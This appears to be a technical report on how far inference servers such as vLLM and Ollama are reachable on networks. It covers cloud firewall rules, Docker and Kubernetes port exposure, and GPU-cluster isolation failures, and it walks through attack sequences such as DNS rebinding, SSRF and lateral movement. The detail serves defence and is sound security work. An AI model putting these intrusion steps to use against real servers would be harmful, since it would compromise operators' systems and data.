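| Port 8000 from 0.0.0.0/0 | The whole internet | Only A | Only A |
| Port 8000 from 203.0.113.0/29 | 2,001 machines: A and the staff machines | Only A | Only A |
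| Port 8000 from the application's group, ports 29500 and 14579 from the GPU machines' own group | 2 machines: A and the application server | 2 machines: A and B | Only A |

A rule that allows all ports from everywhere lets strangers reach the internal ports, even though these listen only on a private address, because the internet gateway translates A's public address into that private address. The rule also covers every port opened later on A or B.

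A security group that opens only port 8000 to all addresses is much safer than one that also opens the internal ports, because strangers can't send messages to those ports. They can still use whatever vLLM offers on port 8000, including the API paths that need no key.

This set also breaks the deployment, because B can't connect to the internal ports on A. An operator who doesn't know why the two machines can't communicate may open all ports to everyone, and the model will then work. Attaching AWS's default group to A and B would also solve the problem. But if 23 other machines already have that group, they would also gain access to every port on A.

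The rule that opens port 8000 to the office lists eight addresses but admits 2,000 staff machines, because their traffic reaches AWS under the office's public address, which doesn't identify individual computers. The application server can't connect, so this set of rules suits employees who use the model directly. The internal ports remain closed to B.

The operator can allow port 8000 from the application's security group. Each port is open only to the machines that need it. The rules don't need to list addresses, so they keep working if A, B or the application server gets a new one. If vLLM needs more ports between A and B, the operator can allow all ports from the GPU machines' own group, which also lets B reach ports 8000 and 9400. A monitoring system that reads port 9400 needs its own rule.

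Rules that name a group can fail, and operators may then be tempted to allow a wide address range instead. On AWS, such a rule matches only private addresses, so if the application connects to the server's public address, AWS doesn't recognise it as a member of the group. The rule also fails if traffic between subnets passes through a separate filtering appliance. In that case, AWS advises naming either the other machine's private address or its subnet's range. The range is convenient, but it admits every machine in that subnet.

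### Why a rule can admit more machines than it seems to

**Shared and changing addresses.** A rule that allows an office's public address also admits visitors if the guest Wi-Fi uses the same address. If employees connect through a commercial VPN service, other customers may have the same public address. An operator working from home might allow only their own address, but the internet provider can later give that address to somebody else.

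Traffic over IPv6 needs separate rules. AWS's *Configure security group rules* describes two options for admitting everyone, "Anywhere-IPv4" and "Anywhere-IPv6". An operator who chooses both and later removes only the IPv4 rule may not realize that the port can still be open over IPv6. It stays open if the machine has an IPv6 address with a route to the internet and the program listens on that address. A server listening only on 0.0.0.0 is not exposed this way, because that address covers only IPv4.

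A Google Cloud firewall rule can contain IPv4 or IPv6 ranges but not both, so a rule that denies traffic from 0.0.0.0/0 does not block IPv6 traffic.

**Load balancers.** A load balancer distributes incoming requests among several machines. In one of AWS's examples, the web servers accept traffic only from the load balancer's group, but the load balancer accepts traffic from the whole internet, so anyone can send requests to the web servers through it. If A stood behind such a load balancer, its reachable set for port 8000 would contain only A and the load balancer, because that set counts only direct connections, but strangers could still run the model through the load balancer.

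On Google Cloud, firewall rules alone may not close a load balancer. For load balancers that accept a connection and open a new one to the server, the firewall controls only the second connection. A separate forwarding rule determines which protocols and ports the load balancer accepts. Google also offers a service for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on groups of machines. When an operator sets up a load balancer there, the service by default automatically adds firewall rules that allow traffic, according to Google Cloud's *Automatically created firewall rules*.

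When traffic passes through an Azure load balancer, network security groups check the original caller's address rather than the load balancer's, so the rules on the machine itself show who can get through.

**Connected networks.** On AWS, a rule can name a security group in a peered network, which may belong to another team. That team can then give its machines access to the machines the rule protects without changing the rule. In Azure, a routing change can widen a rule that uses the VirtualNetwork tag. Journey of the Geek explains that when a subnet's traffic is sent along custom routes, Azure adds the destinations of those routes to the tag. If separate teams manage routes and security groups, the routing team could unknowingly widen the other team's rules. According to Microsoft's definition, the tag may also contain default routes. A default route covers every address without a more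 specific route, so in the worst case, a rule meant for internal traffic might match any source.

Reusing a security group can give another machine access to A without changing A's rules. If somebody attaches the application's group to a test machine, that machine can connect to port 8000 on A. If they attach the GPU machines' group, it can reach the internal ports. AWS also lets customers use one group in several networks, which makes it harder to keep track of which machines have it. Google's network tags, labels that rules can use to select machines, carry a similar risk because anyone with permission to edit a machine can change its tags. For stricter control, Google recommends service accounts, which are identities that machines run under. Only people with an additional permission can assign them.

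An operator may open port 8000 to everyone for a quick test and then forget about it, and the rule stays in force until somebody removes it. If a rule refers to a deleted security group, AWS marks the rule as stale but leaves it for the operator to remove. A stale rule is probably harmless, since the deleted group has no members, but it makes a long list of rules harder to check.

Companies can take weeks to correct mistakes like these. The security company Intruder's *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) found that small organisations fixed cloud configuration problems within 7 to 16 days, while organisations with 1,000 to 5,000 employees took up to 35 days. These figures cover all kinds of misconfiguration, and operators may close an open port sooner than they fix a minor problem. But they would have to be much faster to avoid attention, because Lenhard's decoys received their first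 malicious request within five hours.

### How common are permissive rules?

The most recent broad measurement, by Andrew, covers 3,000 organisations over the twelve months to July 2026. Intruder sells daily checks of cloud configurations, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and the organisations may be mostly its customers. Datadog (2023), which sells monitoring and security software, counted individual machines rather than organisations.

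| Measurement | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with permissive firewalls (Andrew) | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Accounts with exposed services (Andrew) | 76% | 64% | 8% |
| Virtual machines with at least one port open to the internet (Datadog) | 7% | 3% | 12% |

The two most common firewall problems that Andrew found on AWS, in 84% and 83% of accounts, both concern network ACLs, so the 83% for AWS is not the share of customers whose security groups are open to the internet. AWS's default ACL allows all traffic, and these customers may have left it unchanged while relying on strict security groups. Andrew acknowledges that such settings may not currently expose anything dangerous.

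Google's default network opens SSH and Remote Desktop to the whole internet, while AWS's default security group opens no ports to it. Andrew suggests that Google's lower rates come partly from more secure defaults, but this is a weak explanation for the firewall figures. In Datadog's count, Google has the largest share of machines with an open port. Andrew also found that 29% of Google accounts use the default network, close to the 34% with permissive firewalls, so the network's two open ports may account for much of the 34%.

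Datadog's count is more relevant to inference servers, but it is three years old and includes every kind of port, so an intentionally public web server counts the same as an accidentally exposed GPU machine. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has no new figure for open ports, but it reports that the software behind them has more known flaws. The median cloud service had 4 high or critical vulnerabilities in its third-party libraries in February 2026 and 16 by November. Datadog attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding flaws. Many of these flaws probably existed before, but attackers can now look them up.

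A security vendor's 2026 press release on Business Wire gives a much lower figure for AI software, with 1.5% publicly exposed. That percentage covers AI-related software packages in general, most of which have no reason to accept connections, so the share among inference servers could be far higher.

There is less data on ports that are open only within a customer's own network. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) summarises a survey in which 28% of respondents cited unrestricted network access between cloud workloads as a problem. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, and the survey recorded opinions rather than settings. The share of networks with open internal ports could well be higher, because the defaults of all three providers let at least some machines connect to one another on every port.

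## Who can reach a port on a shared network segment?

Any machine on a network segment can connect to a port on its neighbours unless the program using the port listens only on loopback or the receiving machine's firewall blocks the connection. A firewall between the segment and the internet doesn't help, because traffic between neighbours never passes through it. Container software can also open a port that the machine's own firewall seems to block.

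### Why a firewall at the edge misses this traffic

Suppose a neighbour with the address 10.0.0.50 wants to connect to port 8000 on A, at 10.0.0.11:

1. The neighbour compares A's address with the segment's range, 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.0.255, and finds that A is local.
2. It sends a query to the whole segment for 10.0.0.11, and A replies with the hardware address of its network card.
3. The neighbour sends its traffic to that hardware address. The switch, the device that connects the machines, delivers it straight to A.

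The neighbour would send traffic to the router only for an address outside the range. Many offices have their firewall at the router, so it filters what comes in from the internet but not what passes between two desks. (A cloud security group does filter traffic between neighbours, because the provider applies it to each machine.)

Public scans do not measure this population, so the evidence about it comes mostly from software documentation and from tests inside networks.

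### Who the neighbours are

In an office, the server shares the segment with staff machines, printers, cameras and perhaps visitors' laptops. The operator has to consider the security of each device, even if they trust all their colleagues.

In a university laboratory, many people may log in to the same machine. The reachable set counts machines, so it can understate how many people have access. If a student runs Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and 30 other people are logged in to that machine, all 30 can normally use the model, because loopback doesn't distinguish between users. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) lists networks, GPUs and containers among the areas of a shared cluster where users can interact with or observe each other.

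*Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes a firewall for MIT SuperCloud, a shared research cluster, that checks which users are running the programs at both ends of a connection. It allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user, if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's main group, or if the administrators have exempted one of the users. A server is therefore private by default, and a student who wants to share one can start it under a project's group.

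In a rented rack, an inference server may share its network segment with other customers' machines, and the hosting company has to keep customers apart. In a container cluster, the server shares the segment with other programs, which may belong to other teams or customers.

### How Docker publishes a port

Docker usually gives each container a private address on a "bridge", a virtual switch inside the machine. Containers on the same bridge can connect to all of each other's ports, so a hacked web application in one container could reach an inference server's internal ports in another. Other machines can't connect to a container until the operator publishes one of its ports.

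If the operator publishes port 8000 without naming an address, Docker opens it on all of the machine's addresses, including its IPv6 addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this "insecure by default". With Docker's default settings, connections to the IPv6 addresses can reach a container that has only an IPv4 address, so a server in Docker that listens only on 0.0.0.0 may still be exposed over IPv6.

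The operator might try to close the port with ufw, a common firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu. This doesn't work, for reasons that Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains:

1. A neighbour sends traffic to port 8000 at 10.0.0.11.
2. A rule that Docker created changes the destination to the container's address, such as 172.17.0.2.
3. Linux now treats the traffic as something to forward, rather than as traffic for A itself.
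4. The ufw rule covers only traffic for A itself, so it never applies.

ufw may show a rule that blocks port 8000 even though all 254 machines on the segment can connect. Docker also adds a policy to firewalld, another Linux firewall tool, that allows forwarding from any zone to Docker's bridges. Turning off Docker's own firewall rules without replacing them is worse, because machines on the local network can then reach every port of every container on a bridge.

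Docker creates no firewall rules for containers that use the host machine's network directly, so ufw can filter their traffic as it would for any other program. But every port these containers open on the wildcard address is open on all the machine's interfaces, even if the operator doesn't publish it. SGLang's official Docker Compose configuration uses host networking.

### When 127.0.0.1 did not mean "this machine only"

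Operators can tell Docker to publish a port only to 127.0.0.1. Before version 28.0.0, this blocked access from the internet, but other machines on the same network segment could sometimes still reach the port, as polarathene reported in 2023 in *Publishing ports explicitly to private networks should not be accessible from LAN*.

Suppose vLLM runs in a container on A with the address 172.17.0.2, and the operator has published port 8000 to 127.0.0.1. Inside the container, vLLM has to listen beyond loopback for publishing to work. A neighbour can then connect as follows:

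1. The neighbour adds a route to its own table that sends traffic for 172.17.0.2 through A.
2. A receives the traffic and forwards it, because Docker turns on forwarding in order to connect containers to the network.
3. Docker's firewall rules allow the traffic, because port 8000 is published. They don't check that the operator published it only to loopback.

A neighbour can create a route to the container without anyone's permission. A staff machine behind a router normally can't reach the container this way, because the router would also need a route to it. On the corporate network from the running example, the flaw therefore exposes port 8000 to the 254 machines on the segment, but not to the 2,000 staff machines if they connect through a router. According to polarathene, the flaw doesn't affect AWS's virtual networks by default. In the tests, it didn't affect programs outside containers,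 so vLLM installed directly on A would have stayed private.

Docker (2025) acknowledged in its announcement of version 28 that other machines on the same network segment could reach even unpublished ports if the host's general firewall policy allowed forwarding. For years, some users had raised concerns about exposure to local networks. The company explained that early users mostly ran Docker on single machines for development, where the extra exposure mattered less.

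Docker version 28.0.0, released on 19 February 2025, blocks other hosts on the same network segment from reaching ports published to loopback and all unpublished ports. Docker announced the change as general hardening rather than a fix for a single vulnerability, but described the loopback problem as a security issue in the release notes (Docker, 2025).

Some settings weaken the new protection:

| Setting | What it allows |
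|---|---|
| "nat-unprotected" mode for a bridge | Neighbours can reach every port of its containers, published or not |
| DOCKER_INSECURE_NO_IPTABLES_RAW=1, for systems that lack a Linux firewall feature | Neighbours can again reach ports published to 127.0.0.1 |
| "allow-direct-routing" | Other machines with a route can connect directly to any published port |
| "trusted_host_interfaces" for a bridge | The same, but only through the network interfaces that the operator lists |

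Changing Docker's default publishing address to 127.0.0.1 has no effect on services in Swarm, Docker's system for running containers on several machines, because Docker always publishes their ports on 0.0.0.0.

Publishing a port to a particular network address protects it less than it seems to, even in current versions of Docker. Suppose A has a second interface, 192.168.50.1, that connects only to B, and the operator publishes internal port 29500 to that address. Docker warns that a machine on A's other network can still reach the port by sending traffic for 192.168.50.1 through 10.0.0.11, if forwarding is on. A private address also failed to keep a port private in vLLM's cache-transfer flaw, but Docker's behaviour is documented and no patch will change it.

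### The firewall reload flaw

Docker versions 28.2.0 to 28.3.2 could lose part of the new protection when an administrator reloaded firewalld. A reload deletes Docker's firewall rules, which Docker then has to recreate. These versions did not recreate the rules that stop outside traffic from going directly to a container's address. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Moby firewalld reload makes published container ports accessible from remote hosts* (2025), hosts on the same segment with a suitable route could then reach published ports, including those published only to loopback, but not unpublished ports.

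Docker 28.3.3 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54388, on 29 July 2025. On an older version, the administrator can restart Docker after each reload. The flaw did not affect Docker Desktop, the edition for personal computers, or Docker's "rootless" mode, which runs without administrator rights.

The flaw's severity score is only 4.6 out of 10, partly because the attacker must be on a nearby network and partly because the score is based on limited harm. On an inference server where the port belongs to a program that runs code from incoming messages, the attacker could do more harm by taking over whatever that program can access.

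This table shows how many machines can reach port 8000 on A, counting A itself, if A is on the shared segment of 254 machines and Docker otherwise has its default settings:

| How the operator runs vLLM | Machines that can reach port 8000 |
|---|---|
| Without a container, listening on 127.0.0.1 | 1 |
| In Docker, published without an address, with a ufw rule blocking port 8000 | 254 |
| In Docker before 28.0.0, published to 127.0.0.1 | 254 |
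| In Docker 28.3.3, published to 127.0.0.1 | 1 |
| In Docker 28.2.0 to 28.3.2, published to 127.0.0.1, after a firewalld reload | 254 |

Docker and firewalld still interfere with each other. Docker (2026) lists a fix in version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, for rules that Docker failed to restore after somebody stopped firewalld or started it late. Two weeks earlier, version 29.9.3 fixed a flaw in which Swarm networks lost encryption and protection against forged traffic after firewalld deleted Docker's rules. A port that is closed when an operator checks it may not stay closed after the next firewall change.

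### Kubernetes connects everything by default

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. The network is flat, which means that a pod can connect to any other pod, whichever machine (node) it is on. A cluster can therefore work like one large segment even if its nodes are in different racks.

An operator can restrict connections with network policies. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that a pod accepts all incoming connections until a policy for incoming traffic selects it. A policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects the pods, supports policies. Kubernetes accepts the policy either way, so an operator could wrongly believe that the policy is working.

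Many applications come without active policies. Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*, installed 287 open-source applications in test clusters and recorded 241 cases in which network policies were missing or turned off. All but two of these were among the 244 applications packaged for sharing or for production. The other two were among 46 applications that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain for their own use. (These two groups add up to 290, three more than the stated total of 287.) 

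Bufalino and colleagues suggest that people who package software for others favour a wide range of features over strict defaults. The study's tests don't show how many real clusters are open, because operators can add their own policies.

A Kubernetes configuration can list a container's ports, but the list is only documentation, and other pods can also reach ports that aren't on it. The researchers found 188 cases of such undeclared ports in their tests. In Concourse, a program that automates software builds, some of these ports gave access to the build machines. Concourse's developers meant them to be reachable only over loopback, but any pod in the cluster could connect, and the researchers used them to start containers of their choosing. An inference server's internal ports carry a similar risk.

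### Host networking

A pod can also use its node's network directly, which Kubernetes calls host networking. The pod then has the node's address, and its ports open on the node's interfaces. Bufalino and colleagues found only 11 cases, but they name machine learning as one reason to use host networking, because it suits programs that move a lot of data. Host networking may therefore be more common among inference servers than in their sample.

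Host networking also weakens network policies. According to the Kubernetes documentation, most network plugins can't distinguish the traffic of a pod that uses host networking from the node's other traffic, so they ignore the pod when applying policies.

Suppose A and B belong to a Kubernetes cluster of 20 machines, all on the segment of 254, and the cluster runs 600 ordinary pods. vLLM runs in one pod on A and one on B, and internal port 29500 is open on all of its pod's interfaces. Machines outside the cluster have no route to the pods' addresses.

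| Set-up of the vLLM pods | Who can reach port 29500 on A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networking, no policy | All pods and the 20 cluster machines |
| Ordinary networking, policy that admits only B's pod | The two vLLM pods and machine A |
| Host networking, no policy | All pods and all 254 machines on the segment |
| Host networking, the same policy | With most plugins, the same as without a policy |

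Machine A still has access under the policy because Kubernetes always lets a node connect to its own pods. This exception can also let in other programs. For example, if a monitoring pod on A uses host networking, its connections look like A's own, so an intruder who takes over that pod can reach port 29500 despite the policy.

### GPU clusters with several customers

Companies that rent out GPU clusters often give customers full control of whole machines, so the network has to separate customers from each other. These clusters usually have a front-end network, which connects machines to storage and the internet, and a back-end network, which moves data between GPUs.

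Ethernet networks usually separate machines with virtual LANs (VLANs). Switches label traffic with a VLAN number and deliver it only to machines in the same VLAN. VXLAN does something similar across larger networks. If A and B have a VLAN to themselves, only those two machines can reach port 29500 on A. If the provider puts them on the 254-machine segment without a VLAN or another filter, the other 252 machines, which may belong to other customers, can reach it too.

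Many back-end networks use InfiniBand, a fast network technology from supercomputing. Oracle, which rents out such clusters, explains that InfiniBand was designed for places with many users but no hostile ones. A central program called the subnet manager divides the network into partitions, which resemble VLANs. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one bit shows whether the membership is full or limited. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members.

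This distinction matters because every machine belongs to a default partition, through which the subnet manager controls the network. If customers are full members of the default partition, they can reach each other through it, even if the provider has carefully set up a separate partition for each customer. Oracle makes each customer's machines full members of that customer's partition and only limited members of the default one. Both the network adapters and the switches enforce these memberships.

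An adapter's partitions depend on its hardware identifier, which a customer with full control of the machine can change to impersonate another machine. Oracle therefore gives the subnet manager a map of which identifier belongs at which switch port, and the subnet manager shuts down any link that doesn't match. Separate management keys, which Oracle changes daily, stop customers from reconfiguring the network.

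InfiniBand partitions don't protect the front-end network. If a process listens on TCP port 29500 at a front-end address, another host on that network segment can connect to it even if the partitions are configured correctly.

### Documented failures of separation

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests done for the research company SemiAnalysis on 32 clusters from 25 providers. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.) Some of the clusters' front-end networks had no VLANs or VXLANs.

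One provider had created a separate InfiniBand partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers could see 532 names of machines and other devices, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether they could have read anyone's data.

At another provider, the testers' machines were full members of both their own partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 machines on the network, but an InfiniBand connection test between their own four machines failed. The provider replied that it had handed over the cluster in a rush, before finishing the set-up.

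Some providers enforce the separation on the network card. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer that can run each customer's firewall rules, but in the default mode, whoever controls the host machine can also access that computer. Nanos and colleagues found at least one rented machine where this was possible. If a customer tampers with the card, the changes could remain for the next customer, because reinstalling the machine's software doesn't reset the card.

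In the most serious case, a provider used vCluster, which gives each customer a separate Kubernetes control plane, but let customers share the underlying machines. The provider didn't properly enforce a policy of blocking connections by default, much of its software was more than two years old, and the program that manages containers on each machine was reachable at a public address. The testers had the provider set up a second customer account for them, and they were able to run code in it from their first account.

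Another customer on that cluster sold access to AI models. Nanos and colleagues warn that an intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers, and that changed answers would be especially dangerous for coding agents that run commands from a model. The provider eventually fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) attributes the failure to a configuration that went against the company's documentation.

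## What protection remains when a machine inside the network is compromised?

If an intruder takes over a machine that a firewall or security group admits, the intruder gets through too, because the firewall or security group checks only where a connection comes from. The inference server itself must then provide any remaining protection, for example by requiring a key that the intruder doesn't have. An attacker may not need to take over a machine, because a malicious website can sometimes send requests through a visitor's browser.

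Attackers can also use an inference server to reach the rest of a network. Someone who can reach only the API port may be able to make the server contact internal databases or fetch credentials for the company's cloud account.

### What an intruder inherits

Lateral movement is an intruder's use of one compromised machine to attack others on the same network. Suppose A is on the corporate network, where 2,254 machines can reach port 8000, and an employee opens a malicious email attachment on a staff machine. The intruder could continue like this:

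1. The intruder's program tries common ports at internal addresses and finds port 8000 open on A.
2. It requests /version, which vLLM answers even without a key.
3. It runs the model, or pauses it for everyone, through other API paths that need no key.
4. If one of A's internal ports is also reachable, the intruder may be able to run code on A and attack other machines from there.

The intruder doesn't have to get past any filter, and A's logs would contain only requests from an ordinary staff machine. Requiring a key on every API path would help, but if the employee also uses the model, the key may be in a settings file on the same laptop.

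Some routes to A bypass its ports. vLLM keeps files for reuse in cache directories, which it treats as private. It loads these files without checking whether somebody has changed them, and some of the file formats can run code. If A keeps its cache on a file server that staff machines can write to, an intruder could probably plant a file there for A to load.

It is hard to say how often intruders reach inference servers from inside a company. The ShadowRay attackers moved laterally, but between machines in clusters they had entered from the internet. Decoys on the public internet, such as Lenhard's and Zenity's, show that attackers want access to inference servers, but not how often they get it through lateral movement.

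### How the risk grows with the number of machines

The more machines a rule admits, the more likely it is that an intruder controls at least one of them. Suppose n machines can connect to A, and an intruder compromises each one with probability p in a given year. If these compromises are independent, the intruder compromises none of the machines with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of compromising at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

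The table uses a p of 0.5%, or one machine in 200 each year. This value is an illustration rather than a measurement.

| Machines other than A that can connect | Chance that at least one is compromised within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 (only the application server) | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 253 (the shared segment) | 71.9% |
| 500 | 91.8% |
| 2,253 (the corporate network) | Over 99.99% |

For short lists, the risk is roughly n × p, so removing half the machines removes about half the risk. For long lists, the chance of at least one compromise is already close to 100%, and cutting the list from 2,253 machines to 500 only lowers it to 92%. The cut still reduces the expected number of compromised machines from about 11 a year to 2.5. But to make a compromise unlikely, the operator has to cut the list to a few dozen machines or fewer.

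If p is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the chance falls to 39% for 500 machines and to 1% for 10 machines.

In practice, compromises of different machines aren't independent. Many companies use the same administrator password or the same software on all their machines, so an intruder who has one can often get the others. Shared passwords increase the risk proportionally more when the list of machines is short. Suppose there is an additional 2% chance each year that an intruder obtains a password that works everywhere. The total risk rises from 4.9% to 6.8% for 10 machines, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for the single application server.

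If compromises tend to happen together but p stays the same, the formula overstates the chance that at least one machine is compromised. In the extreme case, where either all 500 machines are compromised or none are, that chance is 0.5% rather than 92%, but an intruder who succeeds controls all 500.

The formula also leaves out indirect routes. A rule that admits only the application server is much weaker if 500 staff machines can log in to that server, because an intruder on any of them may be able to reach A in two steps.

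### Attacks through an employee's browser

Scripts on a web page run in the visitor's browser and can send requests from the visitor's machine. Browsers' same-origin policy normally lets a script read responses only from its own origin, meaning the protocol, domain name and port that its page came from. The policy doesn't always stop the script from sending requests to other origins.

As van Ieperen explains in *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), DNS rebinding gets around this policy by changing the address behind a domain name. Against Ollama on an employee's laptop, it works like this:

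1. The employee opens a page on the attacker's website, which uses the same port as Ollama. The attacker's DNS server gives the browser the website's public address and tells it to remember the address only briefly.
2. A script on the page waits until the browser has forgotten the address, then sends another request to the same domain name.
3. The DNS server now answers with 127.0.0.1, so the browser sends the request to Ollama on the laptop.
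4. The protocol, domain name and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read Ollama's response.

Doussot (2024) describes this attack in *Technical Advisory*, written for the security company NCC Group. It worked on Ollama versions before 0.1.29 (CVE-2024-28224), including servers that listened only on loopback. It took as little as three seconds after the victim opened the page. The attacker could then use or delete models. Doussot also showed that the attacker could steal a file from the computer by creating a model that included it and having Ollama upload the model to the attacker's registry.

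Ollama's developers changed the code on the day of Doussot's report, 8 March 2024, and released the fix six days later. NCC Group had recommended checking the Host header, which contains the domain name the browser is requesting. After a rebinding, the header still contains the attacker's domain, so a server on loopback can reject any request whose header doesn't name localhost or a loopback address. This check blocks attacks from websites but not from malware on the laptop, because a program other than a browser can put any name in the header. For servers that listen on other network interfaces, Doussot recommends authentication.

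An attacker could also rebind the domain to 10.0.0.11 and target port 8000 on A. A's firewall would accept the connection because it comes from an admitted staff machine. Doussot adds that the browser doesn't need a human user, since some servers run automated browsers to collect web pages. For these attacks, p is the chance that a browser on an admitted machine opens a malicious page. That is probably higher than the chance of malware.

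**Requests to 0.0.0.0.** Web pages could also reach local programs without rebinding. 0.0.0.0 isn't supposed to work as a destination, but on macOS and Linux a request to it goes to the sender's own machine. Oligo Security's *0.0.0.0 Day* describes how this bypassed Chrome's block on requests from public websites to 127.0.0.1. The problem also affected Safari and Firefox, but not Windows.

The script couldn't read the response, but a single request is enough to compromise some programs. Oligo's researchers ran Ray on loopback, opened a malicious link in a browser on the same machine, and gained control of it. They reported the problem to browser makers in April 2024. Chrome began blocking the address in version 128, and Apple blocked it in Safari.

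Oligo Security estimated that as many as 100,000 public websites might be sending requests to 0.0.0.0, but its own figures, 0.015% of 200 million websites, give only 30,000. Many of these requests may also be harmless. When van Ieperen checked 45,000 popular websites for requests to local addresses, most of those requests came from bot detection, developers' mistakes or attempts to contact the website's own app.

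### The permission that browsers now ask for

Browsers have since started to ask users for permission before a public website can contact a local machine. The rules are in *Local Network Access*, a draft standard from WICG, a community group that develops new web features. An earlier proposal, which Google paused, would have required each local server to approve such requests.

The draft sorts addresses into three groups: public, local (such as 10.0.0.11) and loopback, which includes 0.0.0.0. If a page from a public address sends a request to a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission. The browser has to check the address it connects to, and repeat the check for every new connection, so changing the DNS answer doesn't help the attacker.

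The draft also requires the page to be loaded over a secure connection. DNS rebinding needs the page and the target to use the same protocol, and inference servers often use plain HTTP. A browser that follows the draft should therefore block most rebinding attacks on these servers without prompting the user. In van Ieperen's tests of Chrome 144, requests to 0.0.0.0 correctly triggered the prompt. Van Ieperen concludes that the permission is effective against traditional DNS rebinding, though the thesis also lists this protection as a subject for future work.

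Visualware (2026), a company whose network tests were affected by the change, gives the dates for Chrome. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in Firefox versions 151 to 153, and CyberInsider reports what changed in version 154. For Safari, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026) proposes code for the check, with a permission that so far exists only for testing.

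| Browser | Ordinary requests | WebSockets (connections that stay open for messages in both directions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and browsers based on it, such as Edge | Since version 142, October 2025 | Since version 147, April 2026 |
| Firefox on desktop computers | On by default since version 153 | Since version 154 |
| Firefox on Android | Planned as of July 2026 | No date found in Mozilla's announcement |
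| Safari | In development as of July 2026 | In development as of July 2026 |

An employee using an old browser or Safari may therefore still lack this protection. A server that relies on the permission remains exposed if any unprotected browser can reach it.

**Servers with public addresses.** Browsers don't ask the user for permission before a website contacts a public address, even if a firewall allows only the company's office to reach that address. Suppose A is in the cloud and its security group opens port 8000 to the office's public addresses. A malicious page opened on any of the 2,000 staff machines can send requests to A's public address, and the security group will let them in. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023) reports a successful test of a similar attack, in which Chrome connected to a home router at its public address. Company networks that use IPv6 can have the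 same problem, because the draft treats most IPv6 addresses as public unless an administrator configures the browser otherwise.

According to the WICG draft, Chrome shows no permission prompt when a page from one local address contacts another. If an intruder takes over the company's internal wiki, its pages could send requests to A through every visitor's browser, even if A's firewall blocks the wiki server. Chrome also treats a page that arrives through a proxy as coming from the proxy's address. If employees browse the web through a proxy with a private address, a public website can contact other local machines without a prompt. The draft describes this as relatively rare, but it is probably most common on company networks.

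A page can also direct the whole browser window to a local address, or open a new window there. Chrome checks neither, because it checks only addresses that load in a frame within a page. The same-origin policy still prevents the attacker's page from reading the response, so this mainly threatens servers where a single request can do damage.

Users and administrators can both weaken the protection that the browser's permission prompt provides. Many websites contact local addresses for harmless reasons, and van Ieperen warns that users who often see the prompt may start to accept it without reading it. If an employee lets a website contact a printer at home and then takes the laptop to work, the permission may still let the website contact machines on the company's network. Administrators can turn the prompt off for particular websites or devices. One example in Mozilla's instructions lets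 any website contact any device under a certain internal domain without a prompt. If A had a name in that domain, it would lose the protection.

The check can also have flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) records one that let a malicious page get around some restrictions in Chrome before version 147.0.7727.55. Van Ieperen found another way past the check, in which a web page hides a short message in a failed attempt to set up an encrypted connection. Firefox sent the message even after the user had refused permission. The method is mainly useful for tracking people, since a program on the receiving machine has to be looking for the message. It doesn't let a website run a model.

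None of this stops malware, which can connect to A without a browser. WICG's draft is not meant to restrict software on the user's machine, because that software already has the most privileged position on the user's network.

### The inference server as a stepping stone

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. The request can reach neighbouring machines on the network. It can also reach programs that listen only on the server's loopback address, because it comes from the same machine.

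When a request contained an image's web address, LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched the image without checking whether the address was internal. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), this flaw affects versions before 0.12.3 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy. The attack began at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the flaw to its main list of security advisories. Sysdig found no public attack program at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and explained which check was missing.

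The attacker may have had longer than 12 hours to prepare. LMDeploy's developers published an advisory on the project's page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack, and OSV dates the flaw's entry in the public catalogue to 20 April. Sysdig counts from a later date because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. Even three and a half days is less time than many operators need to install an update.

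The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes:

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker tried to reach | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | The cloud metadata service | Steal credentials |
| 03:37 | Port 6379 on the server's loopback address | Find Redis, a database that often stores temporary data |
| 03:41 | A public testing service | Find out whether the server can connect to the internet |
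| 03:41 | LMDeploy's start page, its list of API paths, and a second model | Learn what else the server offers |
| 03:42 | An API path that disconnects machines serving a model together | Disrupt the model, or test whether this is possible |
| 03:43 | Ports 8080, 3306 and 80 on the loopback address | Find administration pages and MySQL, another database |

In most of these requests, the attacker was using the image loader to map the network behind the server, not to load images. The loader can only fetch addresses, so it couldn't have sent arbitrary commands to Redis or MySQL, but its error messages could reveal whether their ports were open.

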